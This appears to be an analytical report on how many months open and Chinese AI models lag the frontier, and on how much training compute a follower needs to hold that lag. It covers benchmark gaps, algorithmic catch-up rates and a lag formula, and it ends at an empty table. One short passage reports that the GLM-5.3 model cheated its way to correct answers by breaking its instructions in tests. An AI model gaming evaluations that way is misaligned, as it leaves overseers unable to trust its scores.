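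A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the leading American models. The two institutes asked models to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The most serious result was running an attacker's own code on the target, which the most capable models achieved in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

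Kimi K3 also finished the whole network once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. Moonshot had therefore reached this capability if one success is enough, but was still well short of it if the model must succeed more than half the time.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar split. Kimi K3 did well on tasks with a clear boundary, including forged certificates and browser attacks, but had no verified successes in open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

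None of this disproves Moonshot's science score. The government assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, and the institutes based their overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark, which left a wide margin of error. As of early December 2026, neither institute appears to have published a fuller test of Kimi K3 or any test of its successor, K3.1 Pro, so Kimi K3's general lag on held-out tests is unknown.

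Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, improved far more on some tests than on others, according to Artificial Analysis scores reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works through a computer's command line, the score rose from 13 to 67 percent in three months. Moonshot had kept the same base model and changed the post-training. The score rose only from 47 to 52 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and from 23 to 25 on a physics test.

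Concentrated training on command-line work would produce a jump that large on one test, but it is less clear whether the skill carries over to related work. In Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro almost matches Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 65.7 against 66.4, but trails by 38.1 to 63.3 on a scientific version of the test. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the second result. It also reported a slightly lower score on the main test than Artificial Analysis measured, so developers' own numbers are not always inflated.

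According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. A long lag on future cyber tests of the model would therefore partly reflect Moonshot's caution and understate what Moonshot can build.

### How reliable the tests are

Even in a well-run test, scores depend partly on the set-up. CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu for its mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, a bigger difference than the gap to GPT-5.5 on those tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. The stated error on the first figure was under one point, so differences in set-up probably matter more than chance.

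A correct answer doesn't always reflect a model's ability, either. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular caught the model breaking its instructions in some tests. Of eight benchmarks it reviewed in October, Epoch AI verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to grade the other four.

These problems affect leaders as well as followers, and some of them cancel out in a comparison. They are still a good reason to distrust a difference of a month or two between estimated lags.

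### Which tests show long lags

The same two models look very different depending on who tests them and on what:

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro, lag in months | GLM-5.2, lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's chosen tests | 2 | Under 4 (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | Over 7 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, overall | 8 | 6 |

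Lags are short on bounded questions with a definite answer, such as school mathematics and graduate science. They are longer on abstract puzzles, unfamiliar software and tasks that take many steps. The lag is also longer on visual reasoning, at seven months on Epoch AI's furniture test.

The CAISI scores do not support secrecy as the full explanation for the pattern, since two of GLM-5.2's three largest gaps are on public tests. Those tests are hard and require long work, while scores on most of the public tests with small gaps are close to the maximum. Difficulty and secrecy tend to go together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to the longer lag. The 17-benchmark study has the same problem, because its three reasoning tests show the longest lags and are all private. Separating the two effects would require a private version of a public test, with new questions of the same kind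 and difficulty.

A lag of several months can also mean a very large difference in what the models can do. On the furniture test, which Epoch AI built from 60 photographs of IKEA assembly, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. If it rose evenly, a seven-month lag equals about 36 points, enough to separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds.

For a project that aims to stay six months behind the frontier, the choice of test may matter as much as a large part of its budget. Based on the 17-benchmark figures, a follower that reports a six-month lag on public tests could be eight to ten months behind on unseen questions.

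## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

After a leading lab has reached a capability, others can usually reach it with less compute. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the training compute needed for an already reached capability falls each year. At a rate of 10×, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁴ FLOP a year later. Published estimates run from about 2× to 60× a year. A project with a tenth of the compute used to train a leading model would be able to match that model after about 3.3 years at the lowest rate and about 7 months at the highest.

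### Catching up and pushing the frontier

Better methods also improve the frontier itself, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. This effect can differ a lot in size from the fall in compute needed for a given capability. As Epoch AI points out, distillation can bring a much smaller project close to the level of a 10²⁵ FLOP model, but it doesn't give the leader a stronger model for 10²⁵ FLOP.

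Frontier progress is also harder to measure than the catch-up rate. To find out how much methods improved between 2012 and 2023, researchers would have to train a 2012 design with 2023 amounts of compute. Nobody does that, so they extrapolate from smaller runs. Measuring the catch-up rate requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

A follower cares mainly about the catch-up rate, because it is trying to match capabilities that leaders already have. Frontier progress matters to the follower mostly because it makes the target move faster. Neither rate includes the compute used for research, so even a very high catch-up rate reduces only the compute needed for the final training run.

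### Pre-training from 2012 to 2023

The most familiar estimate is about 3× a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts how badly a model guesses the next word from its number of weights *N* and the amount of text *D* it trained on:

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues let the effective values of *N* and *D* grow by a fixed percentage each year. The equation therefore treats a 2022 model as larger and trained on more data than a 2015 model with the same actual *N* and *D*. They fitted about 90 versions of the equation to the errors of some 231 models on Wikipedia articles and an older standard collection of text. They chose a version that did well at predicting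 the errors of models left out of the fit.

Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens, so savings in the two multiply. In the chosen version of the statistical model, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction per year. The published interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of 5.3× to 1.8×. Epoch AI, where Ho works, now gives a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64× per year, based on updated data.

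One weakness is that the equation treats all labs as equally skilled at any given date. If the labs with the best methods also tend to have the most compute, the fit cannot cleanly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Parker Whitfill, who has produced a rival estimate, argues that progress could be up to nine times slower than the paper found, and Ho has called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

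For a follower, though, 3× is more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate is based on how well models predict text such as Wikipedia, and a model can become much better at programming without improving at that. Ho and colleagues explicitly excluded post-training, and their data end before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that those models' gains on some science and mathematics tests were equal to using about ten times the compute. The 3× figure also captures little of the gain from distillation.

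### The cheapest model at each score

Aaron Scher estimated the fall more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He combined scores from the Artificial Analysis index with Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score threshold, he listed the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then fitted a line to these models' compute over time, on a logarithmic scale, and used its slope to calculate the yearly fall.

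| Score threshold | Fall in compute per year | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 |
| 10 | 70× | 3 |
| 15 | 11× | 6 |
| 20 | 9× | 8 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 |
| 30 | 17× | 5 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 |
| 40 | 16× | 6 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 |
| 50 | 2× | 2 |
| 55 | 11× | 2 |
| 60 | 6× | 2 |

The median is 16× a year. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of 57×, giving no weight to the top three thresholds because they have so few models. After considering other research, he settled on 20× as his overall estimate, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

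The median is a better summary than the weighted mean, which would fall from 57× to 25× if the threshold of 45 alone were left out. The first model to pass 45 was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and probably used far less. Training methods did not become that much more efficient in a week. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 244-million-fold (5¹²) reduction in a year.

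Scher also checked his result against two Alibaba models. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold reduction that equates to nearly 50× a year. Using models from one company avoids comparing an efficient lab with an inefficient one, but this is only one pair, and Scher picked it partly because both models were unusually efficient.

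### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised the estimate in the comments on Scher's post. He suspected that it came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers reputedly used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted mean was 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about this, but noted that the mean had still moved a good deal for so small a change.

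Shah was still right to want separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. A follower aiming at the frontier usually has to match a leader that was already efficient, so it can expect to save less compute than one matching an inefficient model.

He also thought the method was unreliable because its slopes varied so much, in some versions of the analysis from barely above 1× to many millions. Scher replied that this variation rules out confidence in any exact number, but that even the lower slopes are mostly above 3×. That seems right, and it makes Scher's work better evidence against a rate of 3× than for a rate of 60×.

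Two further objections were that benchmark tuning and leaked test questions probably inflate the scores of later models more than those of earlier ones. Scher accepted both as important limitations. The longer lags on unpublished tests suggest the effect is real, but nobody has worked out how much it adds to the catch-up rate.

Shah's last objection was that reasoning models shift compute from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B needed an eleventh of the older model's training compute, but it wrote about seven times as much text to answer the index's questions. Scher estimates that running the whole index cost about $38 with the new model and $3.40 with the old one. Scher thinks this matters little because a single task costs little, even a dangerous one such as building a cyberattack. Shah answered that cost matters for ordinary, economically useful work. Shah's case is stronger for a follower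 that wants to serve a whole country.

Even so, Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catching up, partly because it ignores distillation and post-training.

### The forecasts for September 2026

The two men then made public forecasts about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025. Training it took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. They predicted the least training compute that any model scoring at least 65 would have used a year later.

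| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80 percent interval | Implied catch-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13× |

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the outcome, and the original wording no longer works because Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder. The much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored only 60 in June 2026, so a score of 65 now requires a more capable model than it did before. A fair test would be to find the cheapest model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example on the ECI, where Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives it a score of 144.

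The result would probably not settle the argument. A model that matched DeepSeek's with as much compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B would fall inside both forecast intervals. The forecasts are more useful for showing how close the critic and the author had come to agreeing, although Shah added that he expected this target to overstate the real catch-up rate.

### Gains that depend on scale

Most estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Combining them with the move from older networks called LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.9× gain, compared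 with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding published figures for things they did not test, such as better data, they found a total gain at small scale of less than 100× over eleven years, compared with the 22,000× implied by Ho and colleagues' trend.

Scale explains much of the difference. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy error level, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 amounts of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352× gain. They attribute a further 3.7× to Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gains they could explain, which total 3,360×, or 2.1× a year.

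For a follower, this means that part of the familiar 3× no longer applies. The leaders already use Transformers and already balance model size and training text properly, so neither change reduces the compute needed to match their latest models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold.

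That twofold figure may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that put the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7× and 20×, with the gain rising as compute increases. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning to work better at scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward success. However, it found no conclusive evidence for this.

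How much this hurts a follower depends on the absolute size of its training runs. A university group that trains with 10²⁰ FLOP gets much less from such methods than a national project with 10²⁵, which is well above the 2023 level in the study. But the national project could not benefit from new methods that help only at, say, 10²⁷ FLOP, and its own experiments might not even show that they work.

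The evidence is thin because the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP and the 2023 figures extrapolate from them by at least four orders of magnitude. They also leave out post-training, the source of many recent gains.

### Gains from better data

Beren Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that what people call better algorithms is largely better training data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, because its developers trained it on text chosen or generated to teach the skills that tests measure.

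Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a version of this claim by pairing public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and training the combinations from scratch. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year, well below 3×, but the runs were tiny and excluded post-training and synthetic data.

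*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar view by breaking down one well-documented saving. GPT-2, a 2019 model, cost about $43,000 to train, and a recent model that matches its performance cost $73. By the post's guess, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six and better data for a factor of eight. Excluding the hardware factor, the saving is about 100× over seven years, or 1.9× a year.

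Savings from better public data help a follower with small training runs, because anyone can download the improved datasets. But the savings may shrink as its training runs grow. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most because they have little spare capacity, while large models can absorb a lot of mediocre text.

The most valuable data is not public. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including expert-written examples and practice environments for reinforcement learning. A follower has to pay for its own data or generate substitutes with a stronger model. The usual compute estimates leave out the compute used to train that stronger model, so they make the follower's method look more efficient than it is.

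### A defensible range

Newer research has not narrowed the range of estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress on a general capability scale. Better methods added about 0.30 points a year at fixed compute, and multiplying compute by 2.7 added about 0.17 points, so a year of better methods raised capability as much as using nearly six times the compute. That estimate ranges from 1× to 50× depending on which family of models is used to measure the effect of extra compute.

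Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models without reasoning training. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a knowledge test fell 50-fold between January 2023 and March 2025 at the latest, or at least 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Progress shared by all developers was much slower, at 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. At the frontier, differences in compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance, although the compute figures for some closed models are rough guesses.

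| Source | What it measures | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, for MIRI | Catch-up, overall estimate | 20× | 2× to 200× |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a lower figure of 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. This figure mainly reflects the compute needed to run a model at a given performance, so it is of little use for estimating the compute needed to train one. Policy papers also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes 2× to 6×, while *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes 3× to 60×.

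The compute needed to match a leader's scores on public tests plausibly falls by 3× to 20× a year, with a central estimate of about 10×. Pre-training improvements alone may deliver less than 3×, but post-training, better data and distillation add to the saving, and even Scher's main critic thinks 3× is too low. Estimates above 20× depend heavily on a few thresholds with extreme slopes. For general ability, the lower half of the range is safer, because some of the measured saving comes from training towards the tests.

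A new project may not match the steepest estimates, because they follow whichever developer is most efficient at each date. Mertens and colleagues found that compute efficiency varied 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models, even after allowing for differences between developers and release dates. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a 41-fold difference equals about 19 months of progress.

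## The compute needed to hold a fixed lag

To stay six months behind the frontier, a follower probably needs between a tenth and a quarter of the training compute that the leaders use at the time, and its compute must grow as fast as theirs. These figures come from a simple formula that combines the catch-up rate with the growth of the leaders' training runs. The formula is a rough model that has not been published or tested, but it helps show how much each quantity matters.

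### Deriving the formula

Suppose a leader trains its best model with 10²⁶ FLOP today, and its training compute grows fivefold each year. Six months ago, its best model used 10²⁶ divided by √5, or about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the catch-up rate is 10× a year, the compute needed to match that older model has since fallen by a factor of √10, to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A follower with 14 percent of the leader's current training compute is therefore six months behind.

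In general, let the leader's training compute grow *g*-fold a year, let the catch-up rate be *a*, and let the lag be *L* years. The leader's model from *L* years ago used *g*^(−*L*) of its current compute, and cheaper methods multiply that by *a*^(−*L*). The follower's compute ratio *r* therefore has to be

*r* = (*g* × *a*)^(−*L*).

Solving for the lag gives

*L* = ln(1/*r*) / ln(*g* × *a*).

The numerator is the follower's shortfall in compute, and the denominator is the rate at which the passage of time offsets it. The formula requires no separate estimate of how fast frontier methods improve, because the leader's old model already reflects the methods of its day.

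The formula predicts the lag but not the score gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the evidence on the capability gap between expensive proprietary models and cheaper open ones as sparse and mixed. It adds that the answer depends on how much a user values improvements at different levels of capability.

### How fast the leaders' compute grows

The usual figure for *g* is about 5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90 percent interval: 4× to 6×), or roughly 10,000-fold in total.

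In an older analysis, with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI recommended an estimate of 4× to 5× a year for growth in training compute and checked it against known models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. At 4× a year, that would grow to 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and at 5× a year to 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is between the two, at 2 × 10²⁵.

However, smaller models sometimes outperform the largest ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of under 1.6× a year. Labs were getting more from reinforcement learning and other post-training, which had previously used only about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, so expanding it took little extra.

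Epoch AI expected this phase to end soon because post-training was growing so fast that it would become a large part of the total. More recent guesses fit that forecast. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative post, puts the largest models at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, some 60 times GPT-4, and at 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028. That implies growth of about 3.6× a year from GPT-4 to 2026 and about 3.9× a year from 2026 to 2028.

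So 5× is a reasonable central value for the near future, but it may be somewhat high for the models a follower has to match.

### The share needed for each lag

With *g* at 5, the formula gives these results:

| Catch-up rate per year | Share for a 3-month lag | Share for a 6-month lag | Share for a 12-month lag | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 51% | 26% | 6.7% | 10.2 months |
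| 10× | 38% | 14% | 2.0% | 7.1 months |
| 16× | 33% | 11% | 1.3% | 6.3 months |
| 20× | 32% | 10% | 1.0% | 6.0 months |
| 60× | 24% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 4.8 months |

The rates of 16× and 60× are MIRI's median and weighted mean. The more defensible range of 3× to 20× gives a share of 10 to 26 percent for a six-month lag. The lower half of that range, which is safer to use for general ability, gives 14 to 26 percent.

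At a catch-up rate of 10×, holding a one-year lag takes 2 percent of the leader's compute, a seventh of what a six-month lag takes. Each doubling of the follower's compute shortens the lag by the same amount, about two months at this rate, so closing the last few months takes by far the most additional compute.

The shares in the table apply on the day the follower releases a model. To average six months behind, a project that releases every three months must be only four and a half months behind at release. At a catch-up rate of 10×, this raises the required share from 14 to 23 percent. Releasing every six months raises it to 38 percent.

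### Keeping the share constant

A follower keeps its share only if its compute also grows *g*-fold each year. If it grows *f*-fold instead, the lag increases every year by

ln(*g*/*f*) / ln(*g* × *a*) years.

The table shows the increase in months when the leaders' compute grows 5× a year.

| Growth of follower's compute per year | Catch-up rate 3× | Catch-up rate 10× | Catch-up rate 20× |
|---|---|---|---|
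| 4× | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3× | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.5× | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| None | 7.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

The last row describes a government that buys one large cluster and then stops. Its models keep improving because methods do, but at a catch-up rate of 10× it falls almost five months further behind each year. A project that starts with a six-month lag would be almost a year behind after little more than one year.

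Even rapid growth in compute may not be enough to hold a fixed lag. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. A follower whose compute grew at that rate would fall about two months further behind each year, so a six-month lag would double to twelve months after three years.

Leading developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they still had room to expand. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, and each dollar buys more computing power every year. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that the largest investors in compute were increasing their spending much faster than everyone else.

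When a follower's share is falling, its usual lag also understates how long it will take to reach today's frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) calls the usual lag the backward-looking gap and the time needed to reach today's frontier the forward-looking gap. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a preliminary ECI score that roughly matched those of American models 4.4 to 5.3 months old. But the trend line for Chinese models does not reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model.

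Slower compute growth can explain only a small part of that difference. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, compute growth of 3× a year and a catch-up rate of 10× would have a backward-looking gap of 7.1 months and a forward-looking gap of 8.1 months. More of the difference probably comes from Mythos Preview scoring well above the earlier American trend. Its score is also uncertain, because scaling01 had to convert it from Anthropic's own version of the index.

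### If the leaders slow down or stop

Leading labs cannot increase their training compute faster than the chip supply grows for long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts that labs could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for only one or two more years, by devoting a larger share of their compute to training, and that growth would then have to slow.

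Slower growth at the frontier makes a follower's share of compute easier to keep, but it lengthens the lag for a given share. If *g* fell from 5 to 2.5 and the catch-up rate stayed at 10×, the lag for a follower with a tenth of the compute would grow from 7.1 to 8.6 months. The lag grows because a tenfold difference in compute represents more months of progress when leaders grow slowly.

The catch-up rate might fall too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models methods as a product of experiments, which need compute. In the model's steady state, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of efficiency. In the lag formula, *g* would then fall from 5 to 2.2 and *a* from 10 to 3.2, doubling the lag for any given share of compute. A follower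 with a tenth of the compute would be 14 months behind instead of seven.

That need not be bad for the follower, because the leaders would also be progressing at half speed. The lag in months could double while the gap in capability stayed the same. This result depends on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute limits progress and that adding researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up. They have some evidence for another part of their model from Llama and Qwen model families trained with similar methods at different sizes, but they do not consider it decisive.

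If a leader stopped completely, the formula and Gan's model would predict different catch-up times. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, its own compute keeps growing 5× a year, and the catch-up rate stays at 10×. The formula then predicts that the follower reaches the leader's final level in seven months, the same as its lag. In Gan's main example, catching up takes twice as long as the lag.

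If the leader finds most of the savings, the catch-up rate should fall when the leader stops. In the extreme case where the savings end completely, the follower has only its growing compute to rely on and needs 17 months to catch up. More compute also helps in Gan's model, where a follower that starts six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader.

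### Secrecy in the formula

Secrecy can reduce the catch-up rate or leave the follower with less efficient methods. Secrecy could at most reduce the rate to 1×, meaning that the compute needed to match an old model never falls. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 17 months behind, and holding a six-month lag would require 45 percent of the leader's compute.

A rate of 1× is not the worst possibility, because it still assumes that the follower can use the leader's old methods. If its methods need *k* times as much compute as the best ones available to followers, the lag becomes

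*L* = ln(*k*/*r*) / ln(*g* × *a*).

With a catch-up rate of 10×, using methods that are half as efficient (*k* = 2) adds about two months to the follower's lag, the same as halving its compute. Using methods that are a tenth as efficient adds seven months.

Mertens and colleagues found that technology specific to individual developers could change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61×. A disadvantage that large would add more than a year to the lag. However, the figure comes from an extreme comparison across the whole industry, so it is not an estimate of the leaders' secret advantage over a competent follower. Their more relevant finding is that some of the efficiency gains seem to be proprietary, from which they infer that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

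A fixed disadvantage adds to the lag only once, but the lag keeps growing if the disadvantage does. Suppose the leaders' methods become three times as efficient every year, and an isolated follower's become only twice as efficient. Even with a constant share of compute, the follower falls about 1.8 months further behind each year, with no upper limit.

### Training time sets a minimum

The formula gives a lag of zero for a follower with as much compute as the leader. In practice, a follower that waits for a model's release will trail by at least the length of a training run, perhaps three months, plus the time it needs to work out and test the method.

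The three months of training time is better treated as a minimum lag than added to every lag in the table. Researchers measure catch-up rates between release dates, so the rates already include followers' training time. At a catch-up rate of 10×, a follower with 38 percent of the leader's compute reaches the three-month minimum. Beyond that, more compute helps only if it shortens training or lets the follower do more of its own research.

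The minimum could rise as training runs get longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have become 1.4× longer each year since 2020. It also calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. On these trends, frontier runs would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 2025 to 2029.

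A follower that waited for a leader's release before starting a nine-month training run could not stay six months behind. Doing the same training in three months would require three times as many chips, which would be difficult for a national project with a fixed number of chips.

A follower can get around the minimum by starting before the leader's release, if it guesses the method or hires someone who knows it. It can also apply new post-training to a base model it already has, which avoids another pre-training run. A follower that regularly manages a lag of two or three months is probably doing one of these things rather than simply copying finished products.

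### Compute for research

The formula covers only final training runs, a small part of a lab's compute budget for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Zhipu and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. The Chinese figures cover slightly different twelve-month periods ending in 2025. The companies spent the rest of their R&D compute budgets on experiments, synthetic data and models they did not release.

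If followers can skip experiments whose results the leaders have already revealed, they should be able to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, but Zhipu hardly does. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from its Hailuo video models, and without them the share would be about 12 percent. Three companies are too few to show whether following saves much research.

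The research budget a new project needs depends partly on the share it spends on final training runs. If the leader spends 9.6 percent of its research budget on final runs and the follower spends 22.6 percent of its own, the follower can reach 14 percent of the leader's training compute with 6 percent of the leader's research budget. If the follower's share is like Zhipu's, it needs 11 percent. These shares measure spending rather than FLOP, so the comparison is approximate.

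Inventing new methods may require less compute than these budgets suggest. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than training GPT-2 took, or with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips.

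A quarter of them needed almost no FLOP, because they made existing calculations run faster without changing the results. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for short tests. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's training across many chips, required machines with about 600 times the computing speed of those used for the Transformer.

Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5× a year. If that continued, a typical one would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. But the leaders' training compute has been growing twice as fast, so a follower whose compute kept pace with theirs would use a smaller fraction of it on each of these experiments.

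Barnett's figures probably understate the compute a follower would need. They leave out failed experiments, later tests of whether a method still helps in large models, all post-training, and everything that closed labs have kept secret. Because most spending at the three companies goes on something other than final runs, testing many ideas and checking them at scale likely takes much more compute than the successful experiments alone. A follower with little research compute could probably still invent new methods, but it would struggle to tell which ones to trust in a large training run.

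### Compute for reinforcement learning and use

When reinforcement learning was new, it used little compute, which favoured followers. Suppose a leader uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and one for reinforcement learning. A follower with 10 units in total can match the reinforcement learning and still have nine left for pre-training. Once the leader uses 100 units for each, the follower cannot match either. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from a hundredth of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months.

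This may help explain why open models came so close to the frontier around January 2025 and then fell further behind. For the same reason, lags from that period are a poor guide to the compute a follower needs now. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because the model spends much of the time generating text. A follower therefore needs more chips than it would for the same number of FLOP in pre-training.

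Serving users also takes compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the previous two years. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half to run its products.

A follower that wanted 14 percent of OpenAI's research and training compute would therefore have needed the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again, the follower would need nearly 500,000 by the end of 2026. A project that served few customers could devote almost all of its chips to research and training, which would halve the total it needed relative to OpenAI. But it would have less income and user feedback, and a government that wants to avoid depending on foreign AI would presumably want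 its own model to be widely used.

### Comparison with real models

The best followers have needed even less compute than the central estimate predicts. Scores and compute estimates from Epoch AI allow two comparisons.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Three months later, DeepSeek's update of R1 scored slightly higher on the ECI with about 4 × 10²⁴, an eighth as much. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of only 1.8 in that time.

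The second comparison is with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but labels the figure speculative. Moonshot approached its score in steps:

| Model | Months after GPT-5 | ECI score relative to GPT-5 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
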